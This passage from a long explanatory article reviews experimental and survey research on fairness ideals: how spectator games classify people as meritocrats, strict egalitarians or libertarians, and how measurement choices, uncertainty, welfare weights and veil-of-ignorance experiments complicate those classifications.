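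Countries differ enormously. Rutar gives the highest shares of meritocrats as 70% in Canada, 68% in Australia and 65% in Italy, and the highest shares of libertarians as 71% in China, 64% in Vietnam and 63% in Uganda. The 2020 slides rank the countries by how much inequality spectators left in each condition:

| | Lowest five | Highest five |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality left after a lottery | Norway, Canada, Netherlands, Jordan, Egypt | China, Vietnam, India, Uganda, Algeria |
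| Inequality left when the more productive worker won | Bangladesh, Tanzania, Malawi, Philippines, Israel | Vietnam, Estonia, China, United States, Russia |
| Increase from luck to merit | India, China, Bangladesh, Afghanistan, Uganda | Canada, Australia, Portugal, Norway, Netherlands |

Countries disagree mostly about inequality that comes from luck. Norway and China are at opposite extremes when a lottery decides who gets the money, but countries differ much less when it goes to the more productive worker. *Not My Money to Touch* (Chen, Huang and Mo, 2023) reports that China and India were the only two countries where the source of the inequality made no significant difference. Small samples can't explain this, because these were the two largest in the study.

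The meritocratic countries are mostly rich and Western, although spectators in Jordan, Egypt and Turkey reacted to merit about as strongly as those in Western Europe. AlphaGalileo quotes Almås as adding that the meritocratic countries tend to be democratic, more equal and more individualistic. Rutar reports that the expected share of meritocrats is 40 percentage points higher in the most individualist country than in the most collectivist, and the expected share of libertarians is 30 points lower. However, wealth, democracy, equality and individualism largely occur in the same countries, and 60 data points are too few to separate their influences with much confidence.

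Spectators from more unequal countries left more inequality in the experiment. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway (*Which inequalities do people think are okay?*) that the researchers can't tell whether principles shape institutions or the other way round. People may vote for the distribution they find fair, or get used to the one they live with.

Compared with these national differences, personal characteristics predict little about how much inequality a spectator leaves overall. In the 2020 slides, women's average Gini coefficient was 0.013 lower than men's, and people with high incomes did not differ significantly from those with middle incomes. Rich and poor people may still hold different principles. A meritocrat accepts less inequality than a libertarian when a lottery decides the earnings, and more than a strict egalitarian when performance does. If richer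 people are more often meritocrats, these two differences can cancel out in an average over all conditions.

### Does a "libertarian" approve of the lottery?

The classification rule counts every spectator who leaves the lottery winner's money alone as a libertarian, though some may just be reluctant to interfere. Almås and colleagues agree with a referee that a libertarian in their experiment is someone who finds the existing division fair, but they observe only that the spectator left it alone.

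In *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game*, Telle and Tjøtta (2023) varied how easily spectators could leave the result of a lottery unchanged. Each of 206 American spectators could move money from the lottery's winner to the loser. About half typed in an amount, which could be zero. The others first chose between "I want to redistribute" and "I do not want to redistribute", and typed in an amount only if they chose to redistribute. Both groups could choose the same divisions, but 12.3% of the first group left everything with the winner, compared with 38.0% of the second.

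The rule would therefore find about three times as many libertarians in the second group, although people were assigned to the groups at random. It is less clear which figure is too high or too low. The extra question may have given reluctant people an excuse to avoid a decision, or people who approved of the result may have moved money anyway because they were given a box to enter an amount. Both workers had also turned down a safe payment to enter the lottery, which gives spectators a better reason than usual to let the result stand.

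Reluctance could explain some of the differences between countries if it is more common in some. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, tested this with students at elite universities in China and France. Half the students saw a winner with 12 units of money and a loser with none, while the other half saw a winner with 7 and a loser with 5. Chinese students left the division unchanged more often than French students in both cases, so they were not simply attracted to large inequalities.

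However, a convinced libertarian would also leave both divisions unchanged. Belguise and colleagues add that the Chinese students who did move money distinguished between luck and merit, and that in the more unequal case they gave the loser about as much as the French did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because excluding everyone who changed nothing, whatever their reasons, removes all the libertarians, and the people who remain will necessarily look more like egalitarians or meritocrats.

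The family backgrounds of those who left the money alone are a better clue. Chinese students from working-class and farming families were the most reluctant to redistribute it, while those whose families had closer ties to private business showed no such reluctance. If leaving the money alone reflected a belief that people have a right to keep whatever they get, one might expect the opposite. Belguise and colleagues think many people in China have little experience of influencing how money is distributed, and so hesitate when an experimenter gives them that power.

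Surveys also make it hard to believe that 71% of people in China are libertarians in the ordinary sense. NHH's *Inequality acceptance in China* describes a comparison with the United States and Germany in which Chinese respondents considered hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck. They also supported government redistribution, which libertarians such as Nozick oppose, much more than Americans did and about as much as Germans did.

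Still, reluctance is probably not the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues showed a nationally representative Chinese sample stories of people who got rich during the transition to a market economy, largely through lucky opportunities. The stories reduced support for taking money from the rich. No respondent had to take money from a particular stranger, so many seem to have accepted such luck as a legitimate source of wealth. They judged it about as fair as winning a lottery, far less fair than building a business, and much more legitimate than corruption. None of the three ideals allows for such degrees of fairness.

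People may also disagree about what luck is. Tungodden told Science Norway that in some cultures everything that happens has a meaning. Someone who believes this might leave the winner's money alone because she thinks the winner was meant to have it, rather than out of reluctance or a belief in property rights.

Researchers could distinguish libertarians from spectators who are reluctant to move money by changing the starting split. Suppose a lottery entitles one of two workers to six dollars, but each worker starts with three. A libertarian should move three dollars to the winner, while a reluctant spectator should leave the equal split alone. This would have to be a separate condition, because a strict egalitarian would also leave the split alone.

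Until then, the estimated shares of the other types are uncertain too. If a country had 60% meritocrats, 25% strict egalitarians and 15% libertarians, and half of each group would never take money from a stranger, the experiment would find 30% meritocrats, 12.5% strict egalitarians and 57.5% libertarians. The ratio of meritocrats to strict egalitarians would be unchanged, as long as reluctance to take money was equally common in both groups.

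This could change a main conclusion about the United States and Norway. If everybody who left the lottery winner with six dollars was merely reluctant, the principles of the remaining spectators would be the best guide to the population. Among those spectators, excluding the "Other" category, 71% of the Americans and 54% of the Norwegians are meritocrats. Americans would then be clearly more meritocratic than Norwegians, whereas the published shares suggest little difference.

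## Spectators who fit no single principle

In the US–Norway experiment, about 18% of Americans fell into the "Other" category because their choices matched none of the three principles. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025) ran the six-dollar experiment with 271 MBA students at Cornell University and found a much larger share. From each student's first choice, they estimated that 9.9% were strict egalitarians, 23.2% libertarians and 22.7% meritocrats, which left 44.3% unclassified.

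These unclassified people may combine several principles, or they may hold one principle but lack a fact or belief they need to apply it. They may also fit a principle well enough, with the experiment or the classification rule hiding the fit.

### MBA students who let the lucky keep something

Each student divided money between the two workers in each of three pairs, one pair each in the luck, merit and efficiency conditions. Because the same student faced both the luck and merit conditions, Preuss and colleagues could classify individuals, which the standard design can't do. They classified 6.5% of students as strict egalitarians, 15.3% as libertarians and 28.7% as meritocrats, leaving 49.4% unclassified. These shares were not significantly different from the estimates based on first choices. The table, calculated from their data, shows what the unclassified students did.

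| Choices | Share of all students |
|---|---|
| Took $1 or $2 from the lottery winner, and less from the more productive worker | 19.5% |
| Took the same amount, $1 or $2, from both | 14% |
| Took more from the more productive worker than from the lottery winner | 12% |
| Gave the lottery loser more than half | 4% |

Preuss and colleagues call the students in the first row "moderates". Like meritocrats, they distinguish between luck and performance, but they let the lottery winner stay ahead. They could be combining meritocracy and libertarianism. Someone who gave meritocracy a weight of two thirds and libertarianism one third would take $2 from the lottery winner, because a meritocrat would take $3 and a libertarian nothing. The students in the second row could likewise be combining strict egalitarianism and libertarianism.

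In the third row, about 4% of students favored the lottery winner but not the more productive worker. The standard method assumes nobody does this. The pattern is harder to explain by any principle, and many of these choices were probably mistakes.

Carelessness can't explain the whole unclassified group, though. Its members spent as long on their decisions as other students and were no more likely to fail an attention check. Preuss and colleagues also found that 24.5% of 167 undergraduate business students were moderates. Some moderates may hold a simple principle but be reluctant to act on it fully. For example, a meritocrat who felt uneasy about taking three dollars from a stranger might take only one or two.

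The size of the unclassified group depends heavily on the classification rule. Preuss and colleagues counted students as meritocrats only if they divided the lottery money exactly equally. In a different experiment, Freyer and Guenther (2025), in *Passive inequality and the dilemma of meritocracy*, used a looser rule based only on whether a spectator removed, on average, at least half of the inequality due to luck and whether they removed at least half of the inequality due to effort. They could classify all but one spectator, although only 63% of those classified followed a principle exactly.

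Applying the looser rule to the MBA students' choices gives 37% meritocrats, 28% libertarians, 27% strict egalitarians and 8% unclassified. The share of strict egalitarians quadruples, partly because the rule reclassifies students who took $3 from the lottery winner and $2 from the more productive worker, who were meritocrats under the strict rule. The moderates' behavior is good evidence of mixed principles, but the 44% figure is largely a result of requiring an exact match.

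The MBA students also responded strongly to the cost of redistribution. Introducing a cost raised their average Gini coefficient by about 0.2, compared with 0.01 in the earlier American sample. The effect was just as large in the students' first decisions, so it doesn't come from seeing the costly and free versions side by side, and it was about the same among the undergraduates. These students evidently care about the size of the total, so a researcher who saw only their choices in the costly condition would overcount libertarians. It is unclear whether business schools teach this concern or attract people who already have it.

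### When nobody knows who did better

The MBA students knew whether luck or performance had decided the outcome. Cappelen, Mollerstrom and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour* that even a convinced meritocrat who doesn't know this may choose a nearly equal split.

Suppose two people have worked and one of them has received $20. A meritocrat thinks the better performer should have all of it, but knows only that the high earner performed better with probability *p*. If she leaves the high earner a share *s*, her error is 1 − *s* if the high earner did perform better, and *s* otherwise. She chooses *s* to minimize the expected loss

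*L* = *p*(1 − *s*)ᵏ + (1 − *p*)*s*ᵏ

where *k* measures how much worse large errors are than small ones.

If *k* is 1, an error of $20 is exactly twice as bad as an error of $10. The loss simplifies to *p* − (2*p* − 1)*s*, which falls as *s* rises whenever *p* is above one half, so she leaves the high earner everything. If *k* is greater than 1, setting the derivative to zero gives

*s* / (1 − *s*) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] raised to the power 1/(*k* − 1)

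With *k* = 2 this reduces to *s* = *p*. Larger values of *k* bring her closer to an equal split:

| *k* | Share for the high earner if *p* = 55% | If *p* = 75% | If *p* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 55% | 75% | 95% |
| 2.5 | 53% | 68% | 88% |
| 4 | 52% | 59% | 73% |
| No limit | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At *p* = 75%, leaving the high earner all $20 carries a one in four chance of a $20 error, while an equal split guarantees a $10 error. When *k* is 1, the first option is better because its average error is only $5. When *k* is 4, its expected loss is four times that of the equal split. An exactly equal split is optimal only in the limit as *k* grows, but with *k* = 4 and *p* = 55% the spectator would leave the high earner $10.33, which many people would round to $10.

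Cappelen and colleagues tested this with 222 students at George Mason University. Each student divided $20 between two others in seven situations, in which the probability that the high earner had performed better ranged from 50% to 100%. At 100%, 76% of students gave the high earner more than half and were classified as meritocrats. Most of these meritocrats gave the high earner everything.

They then moved towards equality as the uncertainty grew. The median estimate of *k* among individual meritocrats was 2.5, and about two thirds had estimates above 2. The estimates varied widely, so people who agreed on what the better performer deserved could divide the money very differently when they were unsure who that was.

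Surveys of about 1,000 people each in the United States and Norway gave similar results. Respondents divided a $200 bonus between Andrew and Bob, knowing there was a 75% chance that Andrew had done the better job. They were told to assume everyone agreed that the better performer should get the whole bonus. Americans gave Andrew 70% on average and Norwegians 64%, and only 15% of all respondents gave him everything. In the United States, 26% of Republicans did so, compared with 14% of Democrats. If respondents accepted the assumption, these differences reflect how people handle uncertainty, not what they think the better performer deserves.

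Another possible explanation, besides the loss function, is that a person thinks it fair to give each worker a share equal to his chance of having earned the prize, which is also what someone with *k* = 2 would do. Either way, people choose near-equal splits because they don't know who earned the prize. An experimenter who observed only the choice at 75% might mistake a cautious meritocrat for a strict egalitarian, but observing another choice, made when the person knows who earned the prize, would correct the mistake.

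### Misjudging what earnings reveal

In that experiment, the spectators learned the probabilities. Outside the laboratory, people usually see only what others earn and have to judge how much of it reflects performance. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden (2022), in *Fairness and limited information*, studied what happens when people misjudge this.

Each worker in their experiment earned one point for every word encrypted correctly, plus or minus a random number of points. Someone with very high earnings has probably been lucky as well as productive. The best estimate of a worker's performance therefore lies between the worker's earnings and the average performance of all workers:

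estimated performance = (1 − ρ) × average performance + ρ × earnings

The correct value of ρ depends on how much performance and luck vary, and in this experiment it was 0.56. Someone who neglects the signal sets ρ to 0 and assumes every worker performed at the average level, while someone who neglects the base rate sets it to 1 and treats earnings as an exact measure of performance.

Suppose average performance is 70, worker A earned 100 points and worker B earned 60. Three meritocrats who all want to reward performance proportionally would divide the 160 points as follows. (The numbers are invented, apart from ρ.)

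| The meritocrat ... | Estimated performance of A and B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| neglects the signal | 70 and 70 | 80 | 80 |
| updates correctly | 87 and 64 | 92 | 68 |
| neglects the base rate | 100 and 60 | 100 | 60 |

The first divides the points like a strict egalitarian and the last like a libertarian, although neither holds that principle.

Cappelen and colleagues had 425 first-year students at a Norwegian business school divide the earnings of ten pairs of workers. They randomly assigned some students to see both earnings and performance, and others to see only earnings. Students who saw only earnings chose an equal division about 6 percentage points more often and no redistribution about 10 points more often. These shifts largely canceled out, so average inequality hardly changed, and a researcher comparing only averages would have concluded that the missing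 information made little difference.

The researchers then estimated the type shares, with and without the assumption that students updated correctly:

| Data and assumption | Meritocrat | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only students who saw performance | 81% | 4% | 15% |
| All students, correct updating | 65% | 11% | 24% |
| All students, errors allowed | 81% | 4% | 15% |

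The first row needs no assumption about updating, so it is a good check on the other two. It agrees almost perfectly with the model that allows errors. According to that model, about 10% of the students neglected the signal and 29% neglected the base rate. Anyone who assumed that all the students updated correctly would have mistaken their disagreement about the facts for a disagreement about fairness.

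The students also guessed each worker's performance and were paid for accuracy. Their guesses implied a similar distribution of errors. This is useful support, but they guessed after dividing the money, so some may have adjusted their guesses to match how they had divided it.

Choices alone would not show whether a near-equal split comes from neglecting the signal or from a strong aversion to large errors. To avoid this problem, one experiment gives spectators the probabilities and estimates how they feel about errors, while the other assumes that losses are squared (*k* = 2) and estimates how spectators update. If a spectator had to infer the probabilities and also hated large errors, a model of their choices would have to account for both.

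### Effort under unequal conditions

Even a spectator who knows how much each worker did has to decide how to judge that work when one of them had less reason to try. Andre (2023), in *Shallow Meritocracy*, studied this with workers who collected email addresses for either 50 or 10 cents each, depending on a lottery. Workers who knew they would get the high rate completed 16.8 tasks on average, while those who knew they would get the low rate completed 5.0.

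Suppose worker A completes 35 tasks at the high rate and worker B completes 15 at the low rate. They earn $17.50 and $1.50, or $19 in total. What Andre calls an "actual choice" meritocrat goes by the work each person did and gives B 30% of the total, or $5.70. A "comparable choice" meritocrat asks what B would have done at A's rate. If B responded to pay like the average worker, he would have completed about 50 tasks, so this meritocrat gives him 50/85 of the total, or about $11.20. This is close to Roemer's theory, under which people aren't responsible for the effect of circumstances on their effort. The usual definition of a meritocrat leaves open which of the two is right.

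Andre asked 653 Americans to divide such earnings. Some spectators judged workers who had known their rates from the start, while others judged workers who had learned them only after finishing, so the rates could not have influenced their effort. Spectators gave the worker with the low rate 43.6% of the money in the first case and 44.1% in the second. The 95% confidence interval rules out compensation of more than 0.8 percentage points for the discouraging effect of the low rate. But spectators did compensate for the low rate itself, since this worker would have received only 31.9% without redistribution.

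Ignorance of the average effect can't explain this result. Spectators estimated that workers completed 3.46 times as many tasks at the high rate, close to the true figure of 3.33. Drawing their attention to the effect just before they divided the money made no difference.

Some people would have done little work whatever the rate, and spectators did not know how much their own disadvantaged worker would have done at the high rate. When Andre told them this, many took it into account. From these choices, Andre estimated that 28% of spectators were comparable choice meritocrats, 40% actual choice meritocrats, 16% libertarians and 15% strict egalitarians.

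So spectators had two different reasons for rewarding workers for the tasks they actually completed. The larger group of meritocrats did so on principle, while the smaller group did so because they didn't know what B would have done at the high rate. The smaller group's behavior is also hard to reconcile with the loss function above. A cautious spectator who knew the average effect should have given B at least some compensation, since B would probably have worked harder at the high rate. These spectators gave him none until they had definite evidence. Meritocrats moved towards equality when they were unsure who had performed better, but when they were unsure what somebody would have done, they relied on the work they could observe.

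Andre's additional experiments suggest that the choice between the two kinds of meritocracy also depends on context, such as whether the unequal conditions arose fairly. In a study with hypothetical cases, respondents did not compensate a black employee who did not work hard for a promotion because discrimination left no chance of getting it. Although 81% of respondents considered the circumstances unfair, 96% considered the resulting difference in outcomes fair.

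### Benefiting from someone else's work

Inherited wealth poses a different problem for meritocrats. If one parent worked harder than another, the parents deserve different rewards, but their children did nothing to deserve different inheritances, so no division is fair to both the parents and the children.

Freyer and Guenther created a small version of this conflict by letting workers earn money for a real-life friend. They assume that a meritocrat gives a weight *w* to fairness towards the workers and the rest to fairness towards the friends:

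fair share for a friend = *w* × (share of the work done by that friend's worker) + (1 − *w*) × 1/2

Suppose one worker completes 30 tasks and the other 10, and their friends divide $10. If only the workers matter (*w* = 1), the friends should get $7.50 and $2.50. If only the friends matter (*w* = 0), each should get $5. If both pairs matter equally (*w* = 0.5), the friends should get $6.25 and $3.75. A meritocrat who chose this last division would fit none of the standard principles, although she would be applying a single idea about merit to both the workers and their friends.

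Few people chose such compromises. The 543 American spectators removed about 80% of the inequality when luck had decided the earnings, but only 5% when workers had earned different amounts for themselves and 8% when workers had earned different amounts for their friends. Spectators thus treated money from a friend's work almost as if the recipient had earned it. More than 85% of them made choices consistent with the formula.

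They may still have considered the friends. Only 25 spectators explicitly discussed the conflict in their written explanations, and most of them argued that neither friend had a claim to the money because neither had worked, which left only the workers' claims to decide the matter. Spectators who believed that workers strongly preferred to help their own friend also redistributed less, which suggests that some wanted to respect the workers' wishes. This resembles Nozick's view that people may give their holdings to whomever they like, so a spectator could apply a meritocratic principle to how money is earned but a libertarian one to how it is passed on.

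The theory therefore allows for a mixed judgement, but most spectators sided with the workers. Freyer and Guenther did not design the experiment to measure attitudes to inheritance. The sums were small, and the workers could not decide how to divide their earnings. People might feel differently about a large fortune, or about a child whose parents left nothing.

### Adding an option to the menu

In Telle and Tjøtta's experiment, adding an explicit option not to redistribute tripled the share of apparent libertarians. It also raised the average Gini coefficient from 0.42 to 0.56, lowered the average transfer from 169 to 102 of the 400 points, and reduced the share of equal splits from 41.5% to 31%. Since the available divisions stayed the same, no theory in which people care only about the final division and how it arose can explain these changes.

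Telle and Tjøtta consider several explanations. The new option may have given people an excuse to avoid the decision, given them more time to think about what they wanted, or led them to think the experimenters approved of leaving the result alone. It also saved a step, and people who chose it finished sooner, but spectators who left the money alone in the other version were also quicker than average.

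Part of the effect may instead be due to confusion about what to type. When spectators had only a box in which to type an amount, 12% transferred all 400 points to the loser, compared with 1% when they first had to say whether they wanted to redistribute. Reversing the outcome of a fair lottery makes little sense under any of the principles, and some of the 12% may have typed the amount they wanted the winner to keep. If all of them had, about 24% of the spectators with only the box would have wanted to leave the money alone, and the true effect of the new option would be closer to 15 percentage points than 26. An effect of that size would still be unlikely to arise by chance.

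Either way, the difference between the versions is a measurement artefact, so countries or groups can be compared reliably only if everyone sees the same options and responds to them in the same way.

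## Surveys, policy support and choices behind a veil of ignorance

If one extra question on a screen can triple the share of apparent libertarians, spectator experiments may not measure anything that matters outside them. One test is whether people who divide money differently in them also want different taxes.

Harrs and Sterba (2025) ran this test in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, using 1,975 survey responses from Americans, about 500 of whom took part twice. Each respondent divided $4 between two workers, once after a lottery and once when the more productive worker had won. Based on the two choices, they classified 49.7% as meritocrats, 11.9% as strict egalitarians and 5.3% as libertarians, and left 33.1% unclassified.

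The share of libertarians is far below the 29.4% in the US–Norway experiment. Letting each person make two choices explains little of the gap, because an estimate from first choices alone is only three or four percentage points higher. The sample somewhat overrepresented liberals, which may explain part of the gap.

The respondents also rated four pandemic programs (cash payments, larger unemployment benefits, wider access to Medicaid and paid sick leave), universal health care, and redistribution in general. Harrs and Sterba combined the ratings into an index. Strict egalitarians supported redistribution most and libertarians least, with meritocrats in between. The table gives the gap between strict egalitarians and libertarians in standard deviations of the index.

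| Compared among people with the same ... | Gap |
|---|---|
| (no adjustment) | 0.88 |
| income, employment and demographics | 0.81 |
| and the same belief about what causes inequality | 0.53 |
| and the same position from left to right | 0.35 |

For comparison, the gap between the lowest and highest income brackets was 0.46. The gap between the types was about the same among people with low and high incomes, so fairness does not seem to matter only to the rich.

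These are correlations. Someone who thinks of herself as left-wing might split the money equally because she feels that left-wing people should. The last row of the table is evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, although a ten-point scale is a crude measure of ideology.

The types explain only about 4% of the variation in policy support. Noise is part of the reason, since the figure rises to about 9% for people who took part twice when both of their classifications are used. Another reason may be that tax policy concerns millions of incomes, not two. Fehr and Wu describe an experiment by Raymond Fisman and co-authors in which people could reallocate income across many ranks. Participants cared mostly about the poorest, the richest and those close to their own position, a pattern that a two-person game can't reveal.

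### The same ideal, opposite policies

Harrs and Sterba's model explains why a person's policy views are a poor guide to her ideal. Suppose the government taxes all income at a rate τ and shares the proceeds equally. A voter with income *y*, in a society where the average is *ȳ*, prefers the rate

τ\* = *m* + (*ȳ* − *y*)/γ

where *m* is the tax rate she thinks fair and γ is the weight she gives to fairness. This has the same form as the formula for stakeholders: what she thinks is fair, plus a markup for self-interest, which is negative if she earns more than average. A strict egalitarian's fair rate is 100% and a libertarian's is zero. A meritocrat's depends on how much of the inequality around her she attributes to luck.

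The tax leaves each person with (1 − τ)*y* + τ*ȳ*. If good and bad luck cancel out on average, this is the formula a meritocrat uses to estimate performance from earnings, with 1 − τ in place of ρ. In the experiment on limited information, the correct ρ was 0.56, so a tax of 44% would have left each worker with the best estimate of what he had earned by performance. Meritocrats who agree completely about what is fair can still want different taxes. One who believes that ρ is 0.9 in her own country will want a tax of 10%, and one who believes it is 0.2 will want 80%.

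To measure belief in merit, Harrs and Sterba asked whether success comes from hard work or from luck and connections, and whether people are poor because of laziness and bad decisions or because of bad luck and an unfair society. Each additional point of belief in merit, on a ten-point scale, was associated with 0.23 standard deviations less support for redistribution among meritocrats and about 0.13 less among strict egalitarians. The quarter of meritocrats with the weakest belief in merit supported redistribution as much as strict egalitarians did, and the quarter with the strongest belief opposed it at least as much as libertarians did.

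In theory, beliefs about merit should not affect strict egalitarians. Some people classified as strict egalitarians on the basis of two choices may in fact be meritocrats. The influence may also run the other way, with people who dislike taxes coming to believe that the rich have earned their money.

Surprisingly, the libertarians' beliefs about the cause of inequality predicted their policy views about as well as the meritocrats' beliefs did. There were only 104 libertarians, but the same pattern appeared in a European survey. Harrs and Sterba suggest that these people may share the meritocrats' view of what is unfair but want less government intervention, and may not have thought that four dollars justified intervening. Or they may accept the luck of a single draw but object to systematic luck, such as being born into a rich family. Either explanation supports the suspicion that many spectators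 who leave the money alone are not libertarians in Nozick's sense.

The European survey covered 10,366 people in Sweden, Norway, Germany, Czechia and the Flemish part of Belgium. The divisions were hypothetical, and the policy questions covered wealth and inheritance taxes and government efforts to reduce inequality. The gap between strict egalitarians and libertarians was again large, at 0.55 to 0.74 standard deviations, and beliefs mattered about half as much for non-meritocrats as for meritocrats. It is reassuring that the results held up with different questions and policies. The European meritocrats were closer to the strict egalitarians than the American ones, perhaps because they believed less in merit, but the two surveys measured beliefs differently, so comparing them can't confirm this.

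In *Meritocracy and inequality acceptance*, a comment published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026, Cappelen and Tungodden make the same point about people who share a meritocratic ideal. According to Folkestad (2026), in *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?*, they think a better understanding of what causes inequality could make the debate less polarized. If Harrs and Sterba are right, this could change the minds of meritocrats but would have less effect on strict egalitarians.

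In the 60-country study, Almås and colleagues also report that people around the world think luck plays a larger role than merit in creating inequality, and that they disagree more about the cost of redistribution. Both fairness ideals and beliefs about the source of inequality helped explain people's policy attitudes and how much governments redistribute, while concerns about efficiency mattered less. A meritocrat who thinks luck matters most will often vote the same way as a strict egalitarian, so a country can strongly support redistribution even if few people there want equality for its own sake.

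Many studies that link experiments to politics observe one division per person and correlate the inequality in it with that person's policy views. But the inequality a committed meritocrat leaves depends on which condition she sees, while her politics stay the same. In simulations, Harrs and Sterba found that the correlation shrinks towards zero as the share of meritocrats rises. A researcher could therefore wrongly conclude that fairness doesn't matter for politics in a country where its influence is strong.

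### Asking people what is fair

Direct questions about inequality have a similar problem when they ask people about their own country. An American and a Norwegian who want the same distribution could give opposite answers, because they are judging different countries. In *Great Plains, Few Peaks*, Bechert and Osberg (2026) analyzed a 2019 survey of 51,582 people in 34 countries. On average, 81.5% agreed that income differences in their country were too large. The share was 71.0% in the United States and 65.8% in Norway, although Norwegian spectators tolerate much less inequality than American ones.

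Bechert and Osberg therefore prefer a question answered with numbers. Respondents estimated what people in various jobs earn and then wrote down what those people should earn. In the average country, the median respondent thought that the chairman of a large national company should earn about five times as much as an unskilled factory worker. At large listed American companies in 2024, chief executives actually earned about 372 times as much as production workers.

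The answers varied surprisingly little between countries. Differences between national averages account for only 4.9% of the total variation, and most of the rest comes from the fifth of respondents in each country who favored the largest pay gaps. But this measure squares deviations, so a few people who give very large ratios strongly affect it.

This need not contradict the 60-country experiment, where countries disagreed mostly about luck, because people may see the pay of chairmen and factory workers as a reward for their work.

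We cannot infer a person's fairness ideal from a fair pay ratio of five either. A meritocrat might choose it because she thinks the chairman contributes five times as much. Someone close to strict egalitarianism might choose it to compensate the chairman for long hours and years of training, or because she expects taxes to even out the difference. The tax explanation is hard to check because surveys in some countries asked about pay before tax and others about pay after tax.

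### Reading principles from tax systems

One could look at the institutions people live under instead of asking them about fairness. Economists often describe the values behind a policy with welfare weights. A person's welfare weight is the value that society, or whoever is judging the policy, places on giving that person one more dollar. Only the ratios between people's weights matter. If a poor person has a weight of 1 and a rich person a weight of 0.5, it is worth taking up to two dollars from the rich person to give one to the poor person.

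A tax schedule can imply such weights. Suppose a small tax increase would cost high earners a dollar, but they respond by working less or reporting less income, so the government collects only 80 cents to pass on to poorer people. If politicians think the current tax is right, they must value the high earners' dollar as much as the poorer people's 80 cents, which implies a weight of 0.8 on high earners relative to poorer people. Repeating this calculation at every income level gives a full set of weights.

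*Who Should Get Money?* (Capozza and Srinivasan, 2024) compares the weights implied by American policy with those that Americans choose themselves. In two online experiments, nearly 4,000 participants saw pairs of real people with different after-tax incomes, such as $35,000 and $70,000. Each recipient started with $1,500. In every choice, one option moved $500 from the richer recipient to the poorer one. The other took a different amount from the richer recipient and gave a different amount to the poorer one. The researchers adjusted these amounts to find the point at which the participant was indifferent between the options.

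Suppose she is indifferent between the $500 transfer and taking $1,375 from the richer recipient to give the poorer one $625. The second option gives the poorer recipient $125 more than the first and takes $875 more from the richer one. The richer recipient's relative weight is therefore 125/875, or one seventh.

Capozza and Srinivasan summarize the weights with the formula *c*ᵛ, where *c* is a person's after-tax income and *v* determines how quickly the weight changes as income rises. If *v* is zero, a dollar is worth the same whoever gets it. The more negative *v* is, the more a dollar to the poor counts. The last two columns of the table, calculated from this formula, show the value of a dollar to a richer person relative to a dollar to the poorer one.

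| Source of the weights | *v* | Twice the income | Ten times the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| US income tax schedule | −0.10 | 93 cents | 79 cents |
| US transfer programs | −0.27 | 83 cents | 54 cents |
| Participants' choices (range of medians) | −0.3 to −0.6 | 81 to 66 cents | 50 to 25 cents |
| A common assumption in economics | −1 | 50 cents | 10 cents |

On these figures, Americans want more redistribution than their tax system provides, but less than many economists assume when they calculate ideal taxes. About 65% of participants gave more weight to poorer recipients. Some of the other 35% may be libertarians who wanted to undo part of the earlier redistribution.

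A tax schedule reflects more than a view of fairness. Politicians may leave a tax alone because of lobbying, or because the law has not caught up with public opinion. They may also misjudge how strongly people respond to taxes. If they believe the tax increase above would raise 60 cents while an economist assumes 80, the economist will overestimate how much they care about the rich.

Capozza and Srinivasan tested some of these explanations. Counting only likely registered voters did not change the gap. They then calculated how much extra influence each tenth of the income distribution would need for the participants' combined weights to match those in the tax schedule as closely as possible. The top tenth would need much more than the others, and giving it that influence closes 44% to 58% of the gap. Unequal influence could therefore explain about half the gap, but the calculation doesn't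 show that it does, because it selects whichever pattern of influence fits best.

Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues (2024), in *The Welfare of Nations*, model a government's values as a combination of its citizens' political views, which differ with their life experiences. They find that the French fiscal system gives more weight to people with low incomes than the American one does. Even if the combined values describe a country accurately, they may not match the views of any of its citizens.

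The weights from the experiment are also less reliable than they appear in the table. Among participants with no personal stake, those who saw the recipients' exact incomes had an average *v* of −0.53, while those who saw income brackets had an average of −0.07, slightly flatter than the tax schedule. The published range leaves out the bracket version, so the conclusion that the public wants more redistribution depends partly on how the researchers displayed the incomes. A separate survey question supports that conclusion better, since 67% of participants said they wanted more redistribution than the current system achieves.

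A more basic limitation is that people with different fairness ideals can have the same welfare weights. In an invented example, a utilitarian thinks a dollar does half as much good for someone earning $70,000 as for someone earning $35,000. Another person cares only about unequal opportunities, and gives a weight of 1 to everyone from a disadvantaged background and 0 to everyone else. If 60% of people earning $35,000 have such a background, compared with 30% of those earning $70,000, her average weights also differ by a factor of two. Both would make the same choices in the experiment. Capozza and Srinivasan see this as an advantage, because they can evaluate a tax reform without knowing why people favor it. To find out why, a researcher would have to tell participants about the recipients' backgrounds and see whether their choices changed.

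### Choosing without knowing one's place

In most of these studies, people either know what they stand to gain or have nothing to gain. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls proposed a third possibility, in which people imagine choosing the principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will occupy. They therefore have no reason to favor the rich, the talented or any other group. Rawls thought they would choose the difference principle, which makes the worst-off as well off as possible. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximize average well-being.

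In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) tested Rawls's prediction by having small groups agree on a principle before anyone knew what income it would bring them. In an invented example of the choice these groups faced, each society has equal numbers of poor, middle and rich people, and incomes are in thousands of dollars.

| Society | Poor | Middle | Rich | Average |
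|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 24 | 39 | 25 |
| B | 15 | 23 | 34 | 24 |
| C | 16 | 20 | 24 | 20 |

Harsanyi's principle selects society A and Rawls's selects C. A group could also maximize the average provided nobody falls below a floor, which selects B if the floor is 14. The groups in these experiments tended to favor such a compromise over Rawls's principle. *Choosing Inequality* (Wolf and Lenger, 2013) reports a later experiment in which participants voted on distributive rules. They too generally accepted stark inequality as long as there was a strong income floor.

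A group's decision can't show which principle each member holds. When everyone has to agree, an income floor may be the second choice of people who began with different principles. A floor also leaves largely open how to distribute income above it, and a libertarian and a meritocrat would want different rules for that.

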